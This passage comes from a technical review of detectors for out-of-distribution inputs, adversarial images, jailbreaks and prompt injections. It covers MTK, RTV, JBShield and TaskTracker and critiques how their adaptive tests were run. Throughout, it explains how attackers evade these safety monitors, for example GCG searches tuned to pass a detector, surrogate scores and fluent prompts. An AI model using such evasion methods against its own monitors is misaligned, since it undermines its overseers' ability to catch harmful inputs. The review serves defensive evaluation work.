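Each image contains 3,072 colour values, so a difference of about 1.08 bits per value means the average log-density of house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher. Two other types of generative model also gave house numbers the higher likelihood, as did an average of five Glow models. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

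A bell curve in many dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose normal data follows a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but a typical sample lies about 55 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of e^1,536. Samples almost never fall near the centre because the region around it is so small. For any other dataset with the same mean,

average log-density = constant − (sum of the variances in every dimension) / 2

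A dataset that varies less than the training data therefore gets a higher average likelihood, even if it contains nothing the model was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues derive an approximate version of this result for a simplified Glow, and it holds whatever parameters the model learns. Images of house numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 images and less variance in all three colour channels, so Nalisnick and colleagues say the house numbers dataset "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

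The explanation correctly predicts that turning images greyer raises their likelihood. It also shows that an adaptive attacker can raise an image's likelihood by making it plainer, without seeing the model's weights. However, the image must still do what the attacker wants.

An obvious repair is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose such a test, which caught the unfamiliar datasets in several of the difficult cases. An attacker who knows the test has to aim for an average likelihood instead of a high one. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if the model has squeezed it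 into few dimensions. They therefore estimate the number of dimensions around each image and combine it with the likelihood.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Resultant* (2024) reviews the proposed explanations and calls the problem unresolved, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) proposes another explanation, based on entropy.

### Re-tests of adversarial-example detectors

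An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier mislabel it. By 2017, most attempts to classify such images correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with zero, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector. The informed attackers worked offline, with no limit on queries, and computed changes that would both fool the classifier and pass the detector.

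All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Even against an attacker who knew nothing about the detectors, six were much weaker than their papers had reported, because the original tests had used weak attacks.

One of the ten closely resembles the one-class detectors now used on language models. It compares the late-layer activations F(x) of an image with those of training images s that have the label the classifier has just given x:

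normality score = average over s of exp( −|F(x) − F(s)|² / σ² )

On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more normal than the images they came from, even though the attacker had ignored the detector. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the detector caught attacks by uninformed attackers. An informed attacker who had the detector itself got past it, but had to change the images almost twice as much as without a detector, enough for people to begin to notice. Another attacker, who knew the method but did not have the detector, succeeded with changes of the same size using only 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the defender.

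Training on attacks did not prevent these failures. A detector trained on adversarial MNIST digits caught 98.5% of new adversarial digits from an uninformed attacker, but the informed attacker succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger. So the re-test doesn't show that benign-only training caused the failures.

The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the classifier and measured how much its outputs varied. It still caught 60% of attempts in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, so the defence would have looked partly successful if they had stopped there. A better-designed attack then succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this attack had to change images five times as much as an attack on an unprotected classifier, but the changes were still invisible.

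Attackers also repeatedly broke other kinds of defence. They circumvented seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence tested it against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen recent defences, including several detectors, and circumvented them all with full knowledge of the weights. They report every defence they initially chose, so they did not select only easy targets.

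Earlier adaptive tests often reused an attack that had beaten an older defence, without redesigning it for the new one. Others optimised a quantity that did not correspond to the attack's success, so the attack could fail even with perfect optimisation. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They conclude that good adaptive tests cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

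They found that, for many detectors, an attacker could alter an image so that its activations closely matched those of a natural image from a different class. A detector that measures distance from normal activations can barely distinguish such an image from a natural one. The classifier's label depends on the same activations, so the match also produces the wrong label. Evading the detector and fooling the classifier, which might have conflicted, were therefore nearly the same task.

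### What robust detection would imply

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack is closely linked to giving the right answer in spite of it. In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every other image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses.

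Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that always answers and is robust at half the distance. Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x′. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches for any image within ε/2 of x′ that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

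The search always succeeds, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it must be correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search is far too slow to run on a real neural network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that the result is informative because of this, since evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Researchers can therefore compare a detector's claimed robustness at ε with the best known classifier's robustness at ε/2.

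Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors. The claims for twelve of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One paper claimed at least 75% robust accuracy for its CIFAR-10 detector at a distance of 2.9, whereas the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. The claim for a feature-distance detector, which its paper also used on out-of-distribution images, was at least 81%, where the best classifier reached 59%. None of the twelve papers mentioned that its claim implied a solution to the much better-known problem of robust classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and later re-tests broke many of the detectors.

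The comparison can also show that an adaptive test was too weak. Another CIFAR-10 detector had a 5% classification error, and against an adaptive attack it missed 19% of adversarial examples at a 20% false positive rate. Even if no two of these errors fell on the same image, robust accuracy would be at least 56% at a distance of 4, whereas the best classifier reached 10% at a distance of 2. The detector's paper also reported good detection on MNIST of changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace a typical digit with another, so the reported attack was almost certainly too weak.

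A surprising claim could still be true, since the detector might be a real breakthrough. But certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed, fit the theory. The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 4/255 (4 steps on the usual 0–255 scale for each colour value), and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem covers small changes to an input that has a correct label, so it doesn't apply directly to a prompt injection, which may add whole paragraphs. Asking what else a claim would imply is still useful for text. If a detector caught nearly all adaptive jailbreaks with few false alarms, a developer could make a jailbreak-resistant model by refusing every flagged prompt. A claim to have built such a detector therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to have built that model.

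### Detectors trained or certified against attack

Out-of-distribution detectors face a similar attack, in which an attacker alters an unfamiliar image until the detector accepts it, or a normal image until the detector flags it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that tiny changes of either kind easily fooled the leading detectors. Their adversarial training method, ALOE, trains the model on altered versions of both normal images and outliers. They report AUROC improvements of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.59% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories. ALOE depends on auxiliary outliers, so it isn't strictly benign-only.

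AUROCs measured under attack are hard to compare across papers because they depend on which images the attacker may change. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports separate results for attacks on normal images, on outliers and on both, and describes attacks on only one of the two sets as more realistic. For a safety filter, attacks on outliers matter most, since the attacker usually wants to get a harmful input past it.

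Certification proves a limit on what an attack can achieve instead of searching for attacks. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports two versions of AUROC under attack. The adversarial version uses the highest confidence that any attempted attack produced near each outlier. The guaranteed version uses an upper bound on that confidence, calculated by tracking the range of values each layer could produce if every pixel changed by up to ε. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two. Having both is useful because an attack can fail even when a successful change exists. On an unfamiliar image, all the units in a layer may output zero, which gives the attacker no information about which change would help.

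A certificate covers only small changes to the outliers in the test set. It does not protect against an attacker who starts from a different image that the detector already accepts. In text, attackers are more likely to start from an accepted input than to make small changes to an outlier.

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) obtain certificates without training on outliers. They add random noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model (a generative model trained to clean up noisy images) and classify the result. The added noise mostly masks small changes by the attacker. Averaged over all their detection measures, the method improved on earlier ones by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

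Other builders generate outliers instead of collecting them. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) creates them among the model's activations, then trains the model so that small disturbances to an input die away instead of growing. The builder still has to guess where real outliers will fall.

Recent detectors defended without auxiliary outliers do better than undefended ones, but their results are still modest. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests defect detection in manufactured objects, where each image is compared with a few normal ones. Without a defence, AUROC fell from above 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34 under attack. Values below 0.5 mean that defective items usually looked more normal than sound ones. With the paper's defence and four normal examples per category, AUROC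 under attack was 0.76, 0.62 and 0.59 on three datasets. The attacker did not need to target the nearest-neighbour score directly, because a trained approximation of it was accurate enough.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with changes to how the model arranges normal images in its activation space. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC fell by only 6.72%. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the share of outliers it accepted doubled.

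*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) presents a detector that scores many noisy copies of each image and combines the scores using their median and spread. Using more than 25 copies brought little benefit. The paper tests the detector with attacks that have full access to the model and are adapted to out-of-distribution detection. More noise made the system more accurate under attack but less accurate on unaltered images.

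*TriScore* (October 2026) adds a detector to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier. The detector combines the energy score with two other signals: how close an image is to the boundary between classes, and whether the classifier's output stays consistent when the image is transformed. It had the highest AUROC in 27 of 40 combinations of attack and classifier. Its AUROC under attack never fell below 0.62, while every competing method fell below that on at least one classifier. The three signals tend to fail on different images, which explains part of the advantage. However, the comparison groups results by attack and classifier, which suggests that every detector received the same altered images. If so, the attacks were not designed against the combined score, and an attacker who targeted all three signals together could push the AUROC lower.

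## Jailbreak detection by distance from normal activations

A jailbreak detector can analyze a prompt's text or the activations a language model computes while processing it. Either way, it can reuse scores researchers developed for images, such as how probable an input is and how far its activations lie from normal ones.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter judges text by how well a language model predicts it. The model reads the prompt one token at a time and gives each token x_t a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of T tokens,

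perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. This is low-density rejection corrected for length. Perplexity averages log-probability over the tokens, because otherwise every long prompt would look improbable.

The first automated jailbreaks were easy for such a filter to detect. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps replacing tokens to make a compliant answer more likely. The string usually looks like gibberish. If a request has 20 tokens with a probability of 1/20 each, and the string adds 20 more with a probability of 1/10,000 each, the perplexity rises from 20 to about 447. But if the ordinary part of the prompt is 180 tokens long, the same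 string raises the perplexity only to about 37, which some harmless prompts would also reach.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that attackers can also get past perplexity filters by searching for jailbreaks that read fluently. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) notes that these filters can produce many false positives.

Averaging over the whole prompt may be part of the problem. Nikolenko and colleagues measured how uncertain models were about the next token, using their intermediate layers as well as the last one. The average uncertainty hardly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The trend in uncertainty over the course of the prompt separated them better, especially in the middle layers. But uncertainty fell during harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen models and rose in Gemma, so a builder would need some harmful examples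 to know which direction to flag. The harmful prompts came from collections of openly harmful requests, so the result is weaker evidence about disguised ones.

### Mahalanobis distance

In a typical model with seven billion parameters, each layer produces 4,096 activations per token. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so ordinary distance from the average is a poor measure of how unusual a prompt is. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If benign activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a new set of activations h is

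d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

If two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because the activations usually rise and fall together, and in (1, −1) they have moved in opposite directions.

If normal activations follow a bell curve, the points with the largest Mahalanobis distance also have the lowest density, so rejecting the most distant points is also low-density rejection. Rescaling the activations doesn't change the distance, so this method avoids one of the problems Le Lan and Dinh described. The builder still has to choose a layer and estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 activations. A few hundred prompts can't determine that many numbers, so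 builders either simplify the estimate or first reduce the activations to a few measurements.

Mahalanobis distance works well in many static tests. Derya and Sunar cite a benchmark by Feng and colleagues in which it was the strongest baseline overall at detecting seven kinds of failure in language models. But in earlier adaptive tests, attackers could evade detectors fitted to benign activations by optimising against them. Newer detectors are therefore designed to measure something harder for an attacker to control.

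### Reconstructing the activations of safe inputs

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder, a two-stage jailbreak detector for models that read both images and text.

The first stage trains a separate linear classifier for each layer, using 100 safe inputs and 100 openly harmful ones. From the activations h at the last token of the input, the classifier for layer l estimates the probability that the input is unsafe:

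s_l = sigmoid( w_l · h_l + b_l )

The detector keeps only the layers whose classifiers reach 90% accuracy on held-out inputs. It then represents each input as a list of probabilities, one from each of these layers. In the models tested, accuracy passed 90% as early as the fourth layer.

The second stage trains an auto-encoder, a small network that compresses this list into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It trains on 320 safe inputs, so it learns how the probabilities normally vary together across layers. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

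score = Σ ( rebuilt s_l − s_l )²

On average, jailbreaks produced probabilities between those of safe and openly harmful inputs. Liang and colleagues argue that an attack designed to change the model's output still leaves traces in earlier layers.

The detector's average AUROC across six kinds of attack not used in training was 0.982 on LLaVA, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM. At a 1% false positive rate, though, its average recall was only 49%, 76% and 72%, respectively, and it caught no attacks of one kind, called MML, on any of the three models.

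The results also depend heavily on which harmless inputs the test uses. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mainly used questions from SEED-Bench, while the later one used MM-Vet2, whose questions demand several skills at once. On LLaVA, recall at a 1% false positive rate was:

| Attack | Harmless inputs from SEED-Bench | Harmless inputs from MM-Vet2 |
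|---|---|---|
| MML (request split between image and text) | 100% | 0% |
| JOOD (input transformed to look unfamiliar) | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| HADES (harmful content moved into an image) | 100% | 98.0% |
| VAJM (small changes to an image) | 100% | 79.7% |
| UMK (changes to both image and text) | 100% | 22.3% |

On LLaVA, a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless inputs misses every MML attack. The attacks all scored between 0.44 and 0.54, while a few harmless MM-Vet2 inputs scored as high as 0.75, so the threshold has to be set above all the attacks. AUROC still stayed above 0.96 because the average harmless input scored only about 0.11. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a harmless request to write code that reproduces a figure scored higher than an MML attack.

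Changing the harmless inputs would also make the detector's threshold unsuitable. The earlier version set LLaVA's threshold at 0.075 because 90% of inputs in a third collection scored below that. The average score for MM-Vet2 inputs is higher, so this threshold would flag a large share of harmless requests. However, the detector doesn't simply react to difficulty, since benign exam questions in art, computer science and mathematics had average scores of 0.03 to 0.11 on LLaVA, far below the averages for attacks.

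Liang and colleagues also tested the auto-encoder without the classifiers, training it on raw activations from safe inputs instead of on the unsafe probabilities. Average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so this version usually rated attacks as more normal than harmless inputs. It may have had too little data, with only 320 examples for a very large number of activations. Still, the detector worked only when it used the outputs of classifiers trained on harmful requests, so it is benign-only in the looser sense that its training included harmful requests but no jailbreaks.

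Liang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, and they acknowledge that future attacks might manipulate the model's internal representations. An attacker with the weights could calculate how each pixel affects the score, because both stages are ordinary neural-network operations. The image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke were vulnerable in the same way.

### Testing prompts in batches

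*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes collecting prompts into a batch, which can reveal more than a single prompt, and using a two-sample test to check whether their activations come from the same distribution as those from attack-free traffic. The test needs no attack examples, and it identifies which features of the activations differ, which can help an analyst find the prompts responsible. On a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

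Detection is difficult mainly because attacks make up a small part of each batch. Suppose 5% of ordinary prompts have some feature, every attack has it, and 1% of incoming prompts are attacks. The share of prompts with the feature then rises only from 5% to 5.95%. In a batch of 1,000, about 60 prompts would have the feature instead of 50, which could easily be chance. In a batch of 10,000, 595 would have it instead of 500, an increase of more than four standard deviations.

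### Tracking a prompt's neighbours through the layers

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector by Zhang and colleagues, still judges each prompt separately but tracks how the prompt's position changes from layer to layer. They expect a benign prompt to stay close to other benign prompts throughout the model. A jailbreak contains a harmful request, so they expect it to resemble harmful prompts in some layers and move towards benign ones in others, as the disguise takes effect.

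MTK works as follows:

1. The builder assembles a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 openly harmful prompts, and records the activations at each prompt's last token in every layer.
2. When a new prompt arrives, MTK ranks all 1,600 references in each layer by their distance from it, with the nearest ranked first.
3. It finds the ten nearest benign references and averages their ranks. If the ten nearest references of any kind are all benign, the average is 5.5. If 30 harmful references are closer than any benign one, the average is at least 35.5.
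4. It lists these averages in order, one per layer. This list is the prompt's trajectory.
5. An isolation forest, fitted only to the trajectories of benign prompts, gives the new trajectory an anomaly score.
6. MTK flags the prompt if its score exceeds a threshold that 95% of benign prompts stay below.

An isolation forest consists of many random decision trees, 500 in this case. Each tree repeatedly splits the training trajectories into those above and below a random cut-off at a random layer. An unusual trajectory tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, so a low average number of splits gives a high anomaly score.

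MTK trains its isolation forest only on benign trajectories, but it still needs harmful prompts in its reference bank. Without them, the ten nearest benign references would always rank first to tenth, and every prompt would have the same trajectory.

In static tests with ten kinds of jailbreak and four models, MTK's average AUROC was 0.940, and it had the highest AUROC of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. It caught 93% of ordinary GCG attacks at a 5% false positive rate and 74% at 1%. At 0.1%, the kind of false positive rate a busy service would need, it caught only 19%, while the two other detectors in that comparison caught 12% and 3%.

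Jailbreaks may also have influenced MTK's design indirectly. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on jailbreaks. The published version, which uses 800 references of each kind and an isolation forest, performed best, with an average AUROC of 0.938 on three attacks. The average was 0.838 with 200 references of each kind and 0.906 with 1,600. Replacing the isolation forest with two other anomaly detectors in turn gave 0.814 and 0.878. If these results guided the choice of settings, the detector benefited from attack examples even though it was not trained on any.

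### MTK's adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues also tested MTK against an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. The attacker used GCG, but the search now aimed both to make the model comply and to evade the detector. Each search on MTK ran for 1,000 steps. They ran similar attacks, each designed for its target, on four other detectors:

- HiddenDetect compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusal.
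- SaP learns a safe region of the activations at one layer and flags prompts that fall outside it.
- HSF applies a small classifier to the last layer.
- GradSafe examines the model's gradients, which show how its parameters would have to change to make a compliant answer more likely.

| Detector | Recall on Llama-2-7B | Joint evasion on Llama-2-7B | Recall on Vicuna-7B | Joint evasion on Vicuna-7B |
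|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| SaP | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| HSF | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| MTK | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

This is a large difference, and the attacks on MTK did make the models comply, with success rates of 72% and 88% before taking detection into account. But the test doesn't show that benign-only training made MTK more robust. Zhang and colleagues' overview of existing detectors lists all four rivals as needing jailbreak examples, though Liang and colleagues describe HiddenDetect and one version of GradSafe as using no attack data. Either way, none of the four is a one-class detector. Attacking the Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder in the same way would have made a more relevant comparison, since the overview lists it as needing no jailbreaks.

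MTK was also harder to attack because GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to try next, and the gradient of a rank is usually zero. A rank changes only when two references swap places, and a very small change to the activations usually leaves every rank as it was, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker which replacements would help. The four rivals produce scores that change smoothly with the activations, so the attacker can calculate which replacements would lower them.

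Zhang and colleagues therefore had the attacker optimise three substitutes for MTK's score, all based on distances to prompts in the reference bank. Their main attack tried to move the prompt closer to the benign references and away from the harmful ones. These substitutes may approximate the real score poorly. An attacker could also use a closer approximation of the ranks, or try changes and check the actual score each time. In the tests of defect detectors described earlier, a trained approximation of a nearest-neighbour score was accurate enough to defeat it. The missing gradient makes MTK harder to attack with one common method, but many successful attacks may still exist.

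One of the substitutes clearly produced a weak attack. Zhang and colleagues tried nine settings for how much weight the search gave to evasion, and at seven of them the jailbreak with this substitute worked in 5% of cases or fewer. At those seven settings, MTK caught every attempt, but almost none of the attempts were harmful. The paper still includes these settings in the average recall of 0.85 it reports across all three attacks on Llama-2.

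The Llama-2 result in the table is also not the worst in the paper, which selects the setting with the highest jailbreak success rate for each detector. Another attack on MTK had a slightly higher success rate, 75%, and a joint evasion rate of 0.19. In another case, recall fell to 0.52 while 38% of jailbreaks worked. The paper multiplies the averages to get a joint rate of 0.18, but the true rate could be as high as 38%.

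These figures may be based on a small number of attacks. All nine recall figures for the main attack on Llama-2 match multiples of 1/21 (for example, 16/21 is 0.76 and 20/21 is 0.95). This would be very unlikely if each figure came from 500 attacks, the number the paper gives for its test set. If there were only about 21, a measured recall of 0.76 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.92.

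Zhang and colleagues designed both MTK and the attacks on it. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak's activations close to those of benign prompts in every layer. The evidence supports only the claim that MTK resisted three particular attacks much better than the other detectors resisted the attacks aimed at them.

### Shared sources and alarming-sounding prompts

Zhang and colleagues' own description of their data shows that the reference bank and the test data share sources, although they write that the two came from different datasets, which would rule out leakage between them. They built all the adaptive attacks from requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests that also supplied 100 of the 800 harmful references. The harmless prompts in the adaptive test came from Databricks Dolly, as did 300 of the benign references.

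If the same request appears in both the bank and the test, MTK may recognise that request inside a jailbreak. AdvBench contains only about 500 requests, so some overlap is likely unless the researchers removed it. The effect may be small, because when they took all the harmful references from one source, AdvBench gave lower AUROCs than another collection, SafeRLHF, with two of three sets of benign references. But this was a static test, and they didn't repeat the adaptive test with separate sources.

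The same problem affects the test of false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" or a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. A detector that reacts to words such as "bomb" will flag these prompts. Users with medical, legal or security questions would often run into such errors.

Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested it on harmless prompts that sound alarming, taken from the OR-Bench collection. MTK had 200 OR-Bench prompts among its benign references, so they also retrained the other detectors with OR-Bench prompts labelled as harmless. They tested the four detectors above and three others. SelfDefend uses a second language model to judge the prompt, SmoothLLM compares the answers to randomly altered copies of the prompt, and Gradient Cuff measures how strongly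 small changes to the prompt affect the chance of refusal.

| Detector | Recall, original training | False alarms, original training | Recall, with OR-Bench prompts | False alarms, with OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 55% | 99% | 26% |
| HSF | 38% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
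| SmoothLLM | 95% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| SaP | 73% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| MTK | not tested | not tested | 95% | 2% |

The false alarm rate here is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that each detector flagged, and recall is measured on ordinary GCG attacks. MTK has the best combination of the two, even after the other detectors received the same kind of help. But there is no version of MTK without OR-Bench prompts, so it is unclear how much of its low false alarm rate comes from tracking activations across layers and how much from having seen similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues used only OR-Bench prompts that the model did not refuse, reasoning that a detector reading a model's activations can't be expected to accept what the model refuses. This leaves out the harmless prompts that the model is most likely to treat as dangerous.

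Other evidence suggests that harmless prompts that sound alarming are a general problem for detectors that use activations. Nikolenko and colleagues found that harmless prompts written in the style of harmful ones were harder to separate from harmful prompts than ordinary conversation was. However, MTK still had an advantage on models that accept images. It flagged 1.4% of harmless but alarming-sounding inputs on one model and 7.3% on another, while six other detectors flagged between 11.5% and 44.5%.

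### JBShield and Representation Trajectory Verification

A developer's own adaptive test may miss attacks that work, as happened with the detector JBShield. JBShield computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers attacked it with a version of GCG designed to change both scores, and reported that no attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar designed an attack on the same model that targeted only the harmful-content score, and keeping that score low was enough to avoid detection. Their attack succeeded in up to 53.4% of cases, and in up to 64.1% after they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples.

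Derya and Sunar then examined the activations that their attack produced and built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). In each of three layers, they find the direction that separates the average harmful prompt from the average harmless one. Earlier research had linked this direction to whether a model refuses. For the last five tokens of a prompt, RTV measures how closely the activations align with the direction:

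F(l, p) = cosine similarity between the direction at layer l and the activations of token p

Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers, which the paper calls a fingerprint. This is few enough to estimate a covariance matrix from 100 harmless and 100 openly harmful prompts. RTV then computes the Mahalanobis distance from the fingerprint to each of the two groups and uses the smaller one:

score = min( distance to harmless prompts, distance to harmful prompts )

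RTV sets its threshold so that 95% of the calibration prompts fall below it. It treats openly harmful requests as normal and relies on the model to refuse them. It flags prompts that resemble neither benign nor openly harmful requests, and Derya and Sunar found that their attack on JBShield produced such prompts. Calibration needs no jailbreaks, and 20 prompts of each kind were enough for good results.

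At a 5% false positive rate, RTV caught all 164 prompts designed to evade JBShield. At 1%, it caught 81%. But Derya and Sunar had designed RTV after studying this attack, so its success is weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones. RTV also caught every prompt from five of nine other kinds of jailbreak. Of the remaining four, it caught 96% of a collection of jailbreaks shared online, 88% of ordinary GCG attacks, 72% of prompts from AutoDAN, which generates readable prompts automatically, and 58% from PAIR, which uses another language model to write fluent ones. JBShield did better on the last three, but its builders had given it 30 examples of each kind of attack.

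*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* found two groups of jailbreaks, those that place the request inside an elaborate scenario and those that state it directly. The two groups differ from normal traffic in nearly unrelated directions, so a detector that measures a single direction per layer might not capture both.

Derya and Sunar also ran two adaptive attacks on RTV. The attacker knew the model, the fingerprint, the calibration data and the threshold, and had up to 600 search steps for each of 100 prompts. One attack evaded RTV and made the model comply on 4% of prompts, and the other on 7%. Unlike MTK's joint evasion rate, these figures count the attempts that achieved both aims. The searches took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

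The search objective printed in the paper appears to contain a serious error. GCG looks for text that makes its objective smaller. The term meant to bring a prompt closer to the harmless group is a constant divided by the squared distance to that group, so it gets smaller as the distance grows. If the researchers used this formula as printed, the search favored prompts that looked less like harmless ones. The formula may be a misprint, because the text describes the intended effect correctly. In a preliminary test, though, the attack worked best when this term had the lowest weight they tried, which would make sense if the term was hindering the attacker but could have other causes. Until somebody repeats the test or checks the code, which the researchers planned to release only after peer review, a success rate of 7% is weak evidence that RTV is robust.

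Derya and Sunar attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the attacker's aims, because suppressing refusal supposedly pushes the activations in the opposite direction from looking harmless. Their measurements don't fit this explanation well. At layer 18, harmless prompts had positive alignment, openly harmful ones had negative alignment, and the attack on JBShield produced values near zero, so suppressing refusal had moved harmful requests towards the harmless side. By layer 32, the same prompts had moved back towards the harmful group. It seems more likely that the attacker struggles to control several layers at once, which a better search might overcome.

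RTV also missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, which were not adapted to evade it. Derya and Sunar attribute the misses to the prompts' natural wording, which produces activations close to those of harmless prompts. An attacker who knew about RTV would have good reason to start from fluent prompts like these, but the adaptive tests of both RTV and MTK started from GCG.

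## Detecting prompt injection from shifts in a model's activations

MTK and RTV were tested against adaptive attacks by their own developers, who used automated searches on a modest number of prompts. TaskTracker, a prompt-injection detector from Abdelnabi and colleagues, had a harder test in a public contest, where hundreds of participants tried to get malicious emails past it and several other defences.

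The developer of an email assistant or a search engine knows which text came from the user and which came from outside, so TaskTracker can detect injections by comparing the model's activations before and after it processes the outside text. Jailbreak detectors lack this advantage because the user writes the whole jailbreak, and nothing marks where the attack begins.

### Subtracting the user's request

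TaskTracker checks each outside text in four steps:

1. The language model reads only the user's request, such as a request to summarise a web page. TaskTracker puts the request in a template that asks the model to list what it is about to do, and records the activations at the last token, before the model writes anything.
2. The model reads the request again in the same template, this time followed by the outside text, and TaskTracker records the activations at the last token again.
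3. TaskTracker subtracts the first set of activations from the second.
4. A linear probe converts the difference into a probability that the outside text contains an injected task.

If h stands for the activations at one layer, the calculation is

Δ = h(request and outside text) − h(request alone)

probability of an injection = sigmoid( w · Δ + b )

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fits the weights w and the constant b to training examples. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

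Subtraction removes differences between users' requests that have nothing to do with attacks. Suppose one activation is 5 when the user wants a translation and 2 when the user wants a summary, and an injected task adds 2 to either. A safe translation gives 5 and a summary with an injection gives 4, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the translation. Subtracting each request's own value leaves 0 for the safe translation and 2 for the injected summary. Real activations are harder to interpret, and the probe has to weigh thousands of them at once, but the comparison still rules out some mistakes. Such probes can learn features of the conversation as well as the injection, and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that TaskTracker's comparison holds the conversation fixed.

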